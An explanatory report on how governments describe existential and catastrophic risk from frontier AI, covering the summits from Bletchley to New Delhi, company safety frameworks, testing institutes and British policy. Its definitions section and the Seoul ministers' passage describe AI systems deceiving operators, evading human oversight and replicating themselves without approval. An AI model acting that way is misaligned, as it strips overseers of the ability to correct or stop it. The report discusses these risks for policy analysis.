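# How governments frame existential risk from frontier AI and what they ask of one another

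## What counts as existential risk and how governments write about it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems could cause human extinction or leave humanity with permanently and drastically worse prospects. Researchers debated the idea for decades before governments took it up in 2023. Since then leaders and officials have written about it in speeches, joint declarations, bills and laws, often asking other governments for help, but they agree on rather little. In November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Two months earlier Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had told the UN Security Council that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason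 to pause its further development" or to build new global governance (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026).

The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about interests, but much of it comes from the choice of words. Several of those words have technical meanings that are more precise than their everyday ones.

### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term became common in diplomacy with the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, 28 countries and the European Union described highly capable models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The models this definition covers change as the technology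 advances, and a model at the frontier in 2023 is far behind it now. The declaration also covers some narrower systems with harmful capabilities. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) uses a tighter definition. It chiefly covers large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, and excludes powerful single-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

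Existential risk covers more than human extinction. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) includes any AI risk whose moral significance matches or exceeds that of extinction, so a permanent worldwide tyranny could qualify. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, lists extinction separately from both human disempowerment, in which people survive but AI takes away their power to shape a good future, and long-lived dictatorships that humans run with AI's help. Catastrophic risk is a less severe category, in which the harm is very large but humanity survives. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe but, in these terms, probably not an existential one. Some laws define "catastrophic" by a number of deaths or an amount of monetary damage.

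Warnings about the most severe outcomes in this range tend to give little detail about how they would happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticizes the fact that people mostly describe the extinction risk in "comparatively vague" terms, with few step-by-step accounts of how today's systems could become a threat on that scale. An official who wants to write about extinction has little settled material to draw on.

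Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The House of Lords Library, which briefs the upper house of the British parliament, distinguishes a passive form from an active one, following an international scientific report from 2025. In the passive form, people stop supervising the system because its decisions are too fast or too opaque to follow, because they trust it too much, or because they feel they must keep up with competitors who are automating. In the active form, the system itself undermines oversight. It may do so because somebody designed it to, or because it is misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways that conflict with what people intended.

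Either form could be only a nuisance, as British officials noted in a 2023 discussion paper. In a passage reproduced in the forum post *UK government publishes frontier AI capabilities and risks*, they wrote that a catastrophe would also require AI systems to gain some control over important systems, such as military or financial ones. The officials called that risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed".

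Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement. The process does no harm by itself, but governments worry that it could leave people less time to notice and fix faults. Burnham called the approach of systems that "could build themselves without human control" a "dangerous tipping point". More than 1,300 frontier developers and corporate leaders had already warned in July 2026 that they "could be close to automating AI research", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

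### Three routes to disaster

In the *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the summit's British hosts concentrated on two kinds of danger, which were misuse, where AI helps a bad actor with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems that people would want to align with their values. Six governments and ten companies repeated this division in the Paris Call of November 2026, whose text appears in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call lists "dangerous misuse", including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, alongside the risks of growing autonomy and misalignment.

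Misuse and loss of control call for different remedies. Misuse involves a human culprit, so a government can try to keep dangerous capabilities away from that person. Loss of control can happen to a careful company that obeys the law and means no harm, and screening its customers would not prevent it. Reducing that risk requires testing the system, monitoring it and being able to switch it off.

Conflict and concentrated power form a third route. Advisers to the UK government described one version in their October 2023 scenarios for 2030, in which freely available AI agents unlock new cyber capabilities, leading to "escalating incidents and emerging conflicts between blocks of countries", which makes cooperation on AI harder. Three years later the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, told the Security Council that the world should keep the power of AI from gathering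 in one company or country, Borenstein and Peltz reported. The Bletchley signatories left this route out. A likely reason is that it is awkward to negotiate. Governments can all condemn terrorists, and they can discuss loss of control without accusing one another, but a statement about concentrated power would implicate particular states and their leading firms.

The routes also overlap. The House of Lords Library names competitive pressure, which belongs to the third route, as one cause of passive loss of control.

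### The scale of words

"Extinction" is the strongest and least ambiguous term. "Existential" is broader because it includes permanent disempowerment, and politicians also use it loosely for anything that threatens a country or an industry. "Catastrophic" implies that some people survive. "Severe" and "serious" have no fixed minimum, so they can describe both a cyber attack that closes hospitals for a week and the end of civilisation.

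In the EU's AI Act, "systemic risk" is a legal category, not a level of severity. It covers large-scale harm that arises from the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. A company can fall under this category without any official predicting a disaster.

Officials choose their words about AI risk deliberately, so a mild word is weak evidence that they expect a mild outcome. In October 2025 Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, spoke of "potential future risks" from AI systems that might evade human oversight. He immediately mentioned the danger of hype and scaremongering, and said "I will choose my words carefully." He then said he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios", in a passage that the House of Lords Library quotes. The leaders who signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic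 of Finland published, chose the phrase "serious risks to safety and security". Burnham's office used neither "extinction" nor "existential" in its November release, though both words could well fit a world in which AI improves itself beyond anyone's control.

### How "extinction" entered official speech

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that said "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Professors at Chinese universities and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, also signed, but leaders from Meta did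 not.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that it was kept short to help people voice concern about the gravest risks, which they had found difficult. The one-sentence statement contains no mechanism, probability or policy, which made it easy to quote and presumably easier to sign.

In 2023, two leaders quoted a warning from experts about extinction from AI without making the claim in their own voice. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in full to the European Parliament on 13 September. The *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen* attributes the warning to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts", gives no estimate of her own, and moves on to the AI Act and a proposed scientific panel modelled on the one for climate change. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the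 warning on 26 October. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, qualified it heavily: humanity might lose control of AI in "the most unlikely but extreme cases", nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet, and some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious and the developers themselves were worried.

That same week, scientific advisers in the Government Office for Science wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" an "existential threat" from future frontier AI, but judged it "highly unlikely". Their paper carried a notice that it was not government policy. City AM nevertheless attributed their view to the prime minister's office in the headline *No10: We can’t rule out AI posing ‘existential threat’ to humanity*.

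The Bletchley Declaration, agreed at the summit, does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", and its strongest word is "catastrophic". The host government had used both of the stronger words, or let its advisers use them, in the previous few days, so ignorance does not explain their absence. But other governments also had to agree to the declaration. Who objected to what is not public, and perhaps nobody proposed the stronger words. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* noted that the text did not go as far as AI takeover or everyone dying, and rated the wording "maybe B+".

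Asked in September 2026 about AI and human extinction, Donald Trump said, "No, I don't have any" concerns, and named losing the race with China as the real worry (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The same week, Hinton called a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade "not unreasonable". Two weeks later, Amodei told the Security Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, endorsed the warning, replying, "We cannot ignore them because they are right," but the strongest language had again come from outside government.

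### Whom each kind of text binds

A strong word costs more in some documents than in others, because documents differ in what they oblige anyone to do.

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or press release | One leader or office | Nobody |
| Joint declaration | The governments that sign, sometimes with companies | Nobody in law; the signatories make a political promise |
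| UN General Assembly resolution | The member states that support it | Generally no state; it is a recommendation |
| UN Security Council decision | At least nine of the Council's 15 members, with no veto | All UN members |
| Bill | The legislators or ministers who propose it | Nobody, until it becomes law |
| Statute | A legislature | People and companies within its reach |
| Treaty | The states that negotiate it | The states that ratify or join it, once it is in force |

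The verbs governments use are a poor guide to legal force. In the Bletchley declaration, the signatories "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans. In the Paris Call, they "commit" to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, which sounds firmer, but no court could enforce it. The House of Lords Library says Britain took on "non-statutory principles" by signing the summit declarations.

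Declarations are still worth reading closely, because every government that joins one has to accept its wording, whereas a prime minister can put "extinction" into a speech without anyone else's agreement. The use of "catastrophic" at Bletchley, with both the United States and China present, is therefore better evidence of common ground than anything Sunak said the week before. The rank of the people agreeing also matters, because a minister's signature commits less of a government's prestige than a leader's. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that leaders agreed one text at the May 2024 summit and ministers agreed another.

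### Four questions for any official text

Documents this different become comparable if a reader puts the same questions to each of them:

1. Which danger do the authors name?
2. How likely do they say it is?
3. Who, in their view, must act?
4. What do they ask other states to do?

Answers to the second question take several forms. Hinton gave a percentage and Sunak an adjective. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, assessed the safeguards instead. In November 2026 it reported that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This finding does not include an estimate of how likely disaster is.

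One sentence of the Bletchley Declaration can serve as a test case. The UK government highlighted it in a press release as something the countries had agreed. In it, the signatories say there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", which may be "either deliberate or unintentional" and which they trace to "the most significant capabilities of these AI models".

The sentence describes the danger as harm from what the models can do. "Deliberate" covers misuse and "unintentional" covers loss of control, though the sentence uses neither term. It leaves out conflict between states, unless "deliberate" is read very broadly. "Serious, even catastrophic" covers two levels of harm, so a government that doubted the higher level could sign with the lower one in mind.

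The sentence's only indication of likelihood is the word "potential". The signatories give no probability or date, so a government that put the chance at one in ten could accept the sentence as easily as one that put it at one in a million.

The sentence attributes the harm to capabilities and names nobody who has to act. The statement that developers bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety comes several paragraphs later. By contrast, the Call for Control of 2026 assigns separate tasks to companies, governments and UN member states.

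The sentence contains no request to other states either. The closest is in the next paragraph, where the signatories resolve to work together to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, but leave each government to decide what is appropriate.

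## What the AI summits of 2023 to 2026 declared, and what came of it

The Bletchley signatories left each government to decide what to do about frontier risks, but they agreed to meet again. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed, while the G7 took up frontier AI separately. The number of countries signing roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Signatories described the danger more precisely at Seoul, but largely dropped that description at the later summits.

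| Text | Who joined | How the signatories described the danger | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, with both the US and China | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Build shared evidence; each country makes its own policy |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | "the broad range of risks from AI" | Cooperate on safety science |
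| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "severe risks", including models that evade oversight | Identify thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union, without the US and Britain | Mainly inequality and uneven access | Help developing countries build capacity |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | At first 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | "potential security aspects" | Take up voluntary platforms and principles |
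| G7 at Evian, June 2026 | The G7, with support from Egypt, Kenya and South Korea | "potential risks", including to finance | Finance officials and cyber experts study the matter |

### From catastrophe to "security aspects"

The Bletchley signatories referred to loss of control indirectly, as "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". They said this was worrying because nobody fully understands what frontier models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. In addition to national policies, they planned to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks.

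China accepted all of this but was not part of the more practical work. On the summit's second day, a smaller group met to discuss testing models. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, along with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The same inner circle of ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul six months later.

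The Seoul leaders wrote about danger only in general terms, but their ministers were much more specific the next day. In the texts that the Australian government reproduces, the ministers recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". Their examples included deception and "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission", in which a model copies or modifies itself. The distinction between capability and propensity is useful because a model that is able to deceive its operators may never do so, and testing for that ability will not establish how the model tends to behave.

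The ministers' text describes loss of control more precisely than any other in the series. But it is vaguer about the scale of the harm, because the ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and did not define it. They also asked for more empirical data on highly autonomous systems.

China attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), which gives no reason. Brazil and Ireland, which had joined at Bletchley, did not join this time, while Mexico and New Zealand joined for the first time.

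Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Later presidencies added a reporting framework, through which companies describe how they assess and reduce risks. The leaders at Seoul promised to support the code. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) criticised the G7 leaders for mostly leaving the governance of leading models out of their June 2025 summit in Canada.

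Paris was the first summit where major AI powers openly refused to sign the joint statement. Business Standard (2025) reported that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed the statement on "Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet", and named the United States and Britain as the two countries that declined. China was among the signatories. The summit called for urgent action on inequality and for help to developing countries.

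The United States and Britain explained their refusals differently. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked heavy regulation in a speech at the summit. The British government said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain probably had other reasons too, because a year later it signed a text in New Delhi that was hardly stronger on either subject.

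The New Delhi summit was the fourth in the series and the first in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The United States, Britain, China and Russia all endorsed the declaration. The initial list of endorsers in the Indian Government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) includes every country that had been at Bletchley except Nigeria and Türkiye. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reports that the total of countries and organisations rose from 89 to 91.

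The words "risk", "safety", "harm" and "control" do not appear in the declaration. The closest passage is under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", where the participants note that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The word "voluntary" appears ten times. Most of the requests are invitations to use new platforms for sharing tools, skills and examples, and the participants promise to respect national sovereignty as they cooperate.

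A text signed by everyone can still have substance, as at Bletchley, where the United States and China both accepted the word "catastrophic". The hosts' aims probably mattered more than how many countries signed. According to The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India "widened the lens" from frontier risks and guardrails to economic growth and inclusion, which many poorer countries cared about more. The American government also changed between Seoul and Paris, and the new one had little interest in global rules.

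### Evian and the question of access

Frontier AI returned to the G7 agenda in June 2026, mostly for reasons with little to do with extinction. Days before the leaders met at Evian in France, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the company shut them down worldwide without advance notice. America's closest allies learned from this that Washington could cut off technology they had begun to rely on.

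Leaders therefore spent much of their time on who would get access. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that they discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models for cyber defence. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* described this as a shift from the broad principles of Hiroshima to the more sensitive question of who decides which states and companies to trust.

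The G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), a text about trade and growth, covers frontier models in only part of one paragraph and does not mention loss of control. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" opportunities and potential risks, including effects on jobs, and asked a group of cyber experts to share more information.

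Three weeks earlier, their digital ministers had issued a somewhat more specific declaration (G7, 2026). The ministers warned that malicious people might misuse AI for cyber attacks or to develop "chemical, biological, and radiological capabilities", and that models may have design flaws. They also praised a revised Hiroshima reporting framework and reported that many more companies were taking part. But their declaration, too, leaves out the danger of a model that evades oversight, which ministers had spelled out at Seoul in a text that every G7 member signed.

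The clearest language on control came back outside both series, in the Paris Call of November 2026.

### The thresholds promised at Seoul

The most concrete promise from any of these meetings was the Seoul ministers' plan to identify the threshold at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could take a model past it. They hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit, nine months later. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this plan as a leading result of the Seoul meeting and gave help in building biological and chemical weapons as the main example.

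There is no public record that the 27 countries agreed on such thresholds. The New Delhi and Evian texts contain none and do not mention the plan. No government seems to have announced that it had abandoned the plan.

Politics explains some of this, because two of the leading signatories refused even to sign the Paris statement. But setting thresholds is also hard. To set one for, say, help with a biological weapon, officials have to agree on which harm they mean, choose a test that measures the relevant ability, and explain how a given score translates into danger. The last step needs what evaluators call a risk model, a theory of how the ability they measure could lead to harm. In early 2026 the government institutes that test AI were still debating whether evaluations should use risk models at all, a question they listed as unsettled in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions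 in AI evaluations*.

Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at Seoul, each developer would set its own thresholds for how much risk from its products was too much, without having to wait for governments. The UK government said at the time that the companies would take input from governments and safety institutes when setting them, but in practice the decision remained with the developers.

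### Which companies published their frameworks

The signatories of the Commitments promised to assess their models throughout development, to state when severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and to explain how they would keep risks below that level. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including the Chinese company Zhipu. Their boldest promise, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported, was not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They were to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit.

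Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, 12 companies had published a frontier safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models and tracks these policies. The 12 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and smaller developers such as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates.

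Six signatories had published nothing that METR counted as a framework:

- 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, all Chinese
- Inflection AI, from the United States
- Mistral AI, from France
- the Technology Innovation Institute, from Abu Dhabi

Two other companies were partial cases. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices without setting out a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

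Twelve of the 20 companies had delivered, including most of those at the very front, so the result is better than it looks. But none of the three Chinese signatories had, which matters because the strongest competitors to the American companies are in China. Mistral had not delivered either, so the problem was not limited to Chinese companies.

The count measures publication and does not establish that the policies are any good. METR found that they share a common structure, in which companies evaluate models for severe risks and respond with information security, deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. It also warns readers not to take its index as an endorsement of the policies. Two of the policies issued around the deadline included disclaimers, which drew the objection that a company could drop its promises if rivals behaved worse or its commercial interests changed.

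Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, and loosen the promises in them, without anyone else's consent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, and a policy from 2023 would be of little use now. But a government that relied on version 1.0 at Bletchley cannot hold Anthropic to it once version 3.4 is in force.

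### What became of the safety institutes

Britain launched the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit. It also commissioned a scientific report on AI risk under Yoshua Bengio, as a minister told the UK Parliament. Other governments set up institutes too, and leaders at the Seoul summit said they wanted an international network. Ten members founded it in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China has never been a member.

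In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change reflects "long-term priorities and pace of AI development" and announces that Britain will coordinate the group. MLex, a trade news service, reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025).

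The network's members want different things from it. British officials talk about public trust and the spread of AI. The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the center takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China seems unlikely to join on those terms.

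The technical work has continued under the new name. By February 2026 the members had agreed that evaluators should define their objectives in advance, report their methods so that others can repeat the tests, and state the uncertainty in their results. They also agreed that tests should cover different languages, because safeguards may work less well in some than in others. In July they met again in Seoul and completed their first guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Drawing out the best performance is important when testing for dangerous capabilities, because a test that fails to do so will make a model look safer than it is.

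Some problems remain open. The Canadian institute has argued for openness about methods but would withhold details of tests for weapons and cyber attacks, because those details could help an attacker. The network's members had not settled how to test a complete AI system, including its tools and surroundings, rather than the model alone. They plan to work next on AI agents, which act over many steps with little supervision. That topic is close to the loss-of-control problem that the Seoul ministers described, although the network does not put it that way.

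Pairs of members have gone further than the group. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed a partnership that covers coordinated evaluations and information on frontier risks (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

### Do voluntary texts help, or do they replace rules?

Supporters of voluntary texts can argue that these texts create habits. Officials who meet every few months learn whom to call, and testers who use the same methods can compare results. Critics can hold a company to a safety framework it has published. If governments later legislate, they can start from existing practices.

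The network of institutes is good evidence for this view. The United States refused to sign the Paris declaration, yet it stayed in the network and hosted the San Diego meeting ten months later. The network has survived a change of government in its most powerful member, so it has some independence from that country's politics.

Company frameworks are weaker evidence, because several developers would probably have written them anyway. Companies began publishing them in September 2023, before the first summit, at Bletchley. British ministers were already encouraging this in the weeks before Bletchley, so that summit may deserve some credit even for these early frameworks. Seoul's contribution is easier to see among smaller and non-American companies, where the results were mixed.

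Critics reply that a pledge without a penalty lets everybody look responsible without doing much. Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments but said that regulation would have to accompany them. After AI executives at Evian offered the G7 a common process for setting standards, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* (2026) urged leaders to accept only if governments and civil society took part and the results were enforceable. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), from the think tanks that advise the G7, proposed a lighter remedy, adding common risk indicators and peer review to the Hiroshima process. Peer review would at least have let other participants embarrass those whose frameworks were missing.

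The critics are right that falling short had no formal consequences. Eight of the 20 companies had not published a full framework by the end of 2025, and governments missed their own target on thresholds.

Their stronger claim, that voluntary texts substitute for law, is harder to support. The EU joined every summit declaration from Bletchley to New Delhi and passed its AI Act in the same period, so the declarations did not stop a legislature that wanted binding rules. Britain signed most of the same texts and relied on non-statutory principles. Perhaps the pledges made that approach easier to defend, but nobody knows whether Britain would have legislated without them.

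There is a stronger case that voluntary measures went from what seemed a first step in 2024 to something close to the preferred method. At Seoul in 2024, ministers recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries, alongside action by companies. In New Delhi, participants recognised "industry-led voluntary measures", together with unspecified "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation".

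Most of the promises that succeeded were ones a single government or company could carry out alone, such as opening an institute or publishing a document. Promises that required many governments to agree on how much danger was too much did not succeed. The newest pledge is one that each company can carry out alone. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, with deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. Most of them will probably manage to hire an auditor, but getting a company to hold back a model when the auditor objects will be harder.

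## The United Kingdom: humans must keep control

Britain, which hosted the first AI summit, still wants rules for frontier AI that the United States and China both accept. None of the summits has produced them. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, hopes to reach agreement on them through the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

### The case for a British broker

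The British argument starts from a deadlock. American and Chinese companies lead frontier AI development, and the White House is wary of any measure that could set American firms back, as Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Beijing would have reason to distrust rules drafted in Washington, and Washington would surely distrust a Chinese draft. A third country could write the first draft if both sides will talk to it and its officials know the technology well enough to write workable rules.

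At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" that could draw up "a single set of global principles and standards". He pointed to its alliance with the United States, its ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil. He also listed its memberships of the UN Security Council, the Commonwealth and a Pacific trade agreement, according to *Burnham*, a report in the Norwegian technology magazine Teknisk Ukeblad.

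Few countries have anything like Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Burnham cited its expertise as a reason Britain could be a broker (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had more than a hundred technical experts (Narayan, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026). These experts can tell a government what a model can do, so the government need not rely on the company selling the model or on a rival state. Britain also coordinates the international network of testing institutes, so it already has a place to work out shared methods.

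Burnham's predecessors had a more modest version of this plan. Liz Kendall, an earlier technology secretary, argued in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* that Britain should set standards for the use of AI with "other so-called middle power nations", because working with like-minded countries strengthens Britain in a "bi-polar world". Such a group is easier to assemble than a G20 agreement, but it would leave out at least one of the two countries whose companies matter most.

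### 2023: safety

Most of Rishi Sunak's argument in his speech of 26 October 2023 was about who should test AI models, although the speech is best known for its quotation about extinction. At the time, only the developers tested their models for safety. Sunak said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", because they were competing to build the best models quickly and only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He therefore announced the AI Safety Institute, which would build on a taskforce in which the government had already invested £100 million.

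Sunak took a broad view of "safety" and wanted the institute to examine everything from bias and misinformation to "the most extreme risks of all". The UK government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, put both safety and security in scope. It also said the institute would first gather evidence, which would then "lay the foundations for technically grounded international governance". British ministers have mostly kept to that order since.

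Sunak openly wanted China involved. He had invited it to Bletchley despite objections, and said a serious strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He also promised to make the institute's work "available to the world".

Britain had also been raising AI at the UN. Cleverly, Sunak's foreign secretary, opened the Security Council's first discussion of the subject and said in *United Nations Security Council session on Artificial Intelligence* that the gains to humanity would "surely be immense".

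### 2025: security

On 14 February 2025, days after Britain refused to sign the Paris summit statement, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* emphasised chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech.

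Ministers presented this as continuity. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. That is only partly right, since Sunak had included bias and misinformation in its job. Its testers had probably always spent most of their time on the gravest risks and less on bias and misinformation, the part of the job that was dropped with the new name.

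The government was inconsistent about loss of control when it made the change. The press release does not mention it. In his speech the same day, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", and near the end he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Ten days later, Kyle (2025) used milder language in Parliament, telling MPs that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not ignore them, but leaving out the word "catastrophic". AISI kept studying the danger while ministers gave it less prominence in public.

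Kyle also narrowed the intended audience for AISI's work, which Sunak had offered to everyone. Kyle told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, open or closed, but said it would share the results with "our allies". He wanted "the democratic world" to rally to keep its lead in AI. The new language may have been easier for Washington to accept, given how hostile JD Vance had been to regulation in Paris that week, though Kyle didn't give this as a reason.

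Every model AISI had tested by then was vulnerable to attempts to get round its safeguards, Kyle said, and models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. In May 2025 AISI published a research agenda and a refined mission to build scientific evidence on the most serious risks, as techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) reported.

### 2026: control

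British ministers gradually returned to the larger danger. In September 2025 Lammy, as deputy prime minister, told the Security Council that "superintelligence is on the horizon" (Lammy, *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security*, 2025). In July 2026, two weeks before Burnham took office, Yvette Cooper, then foreign secretary, called for global rules and warned against waiting for an "AI Hiroshima" before acting (Stan, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*, 2026). She was still talking mainly about security. The National's *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK's Cooper warns* (2026) describes her aim as cooperation before the technology "falls into wrong hands".

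Her successor, Ed Miliband, went further that September, telling the Security Council that the AI developers' warnings were right. Sunak had treated such warnings only as a reason for caution. Miliband's endorsement commits the government to more, because a later minister cannot easily argue instead that experts disagree.

Miliband's remedy was less drastic than some others the Council heard. Britain backed global standards, while the United States opposed new international governance structures (Pandey, *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio called for licensing of frontier AI at the same meeting (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Licensing would require a company to get permission before going ahead, whereas a standard may only describe good practice. Five days later, Miliband included AI among his priorities at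 the Labour Party conference, along with Ukraine, closer ties with the EU and climate change (Miliband, *Ed Miliband addresses party conference for first time as Foreign Secretary*, 2026).

Another minister, Narayan, sounded less sure. On the day of Miliband's conference speech, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026) quoted him as being "much more focused" on cybersecurity. He was also concerned about biological and chemical risks and about models that exceed their instructions, but thought the steps needed to turn these into an existential question were "quite significant and severe". Even so, he called testing "good but clearly insufficient".

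By 30 November Burnham had made control the main subject. He told MPs on the Liaison Committee, which questions the prime minister, that AI might soon improve itself in ways people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. AISI had just warned him in a letter that capabilities could advance faster than oversight, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before. Burnham was talking about AI development inside companies that may be trying to behave well, whereas Kyle had mostly talked about criminals and hostile states.

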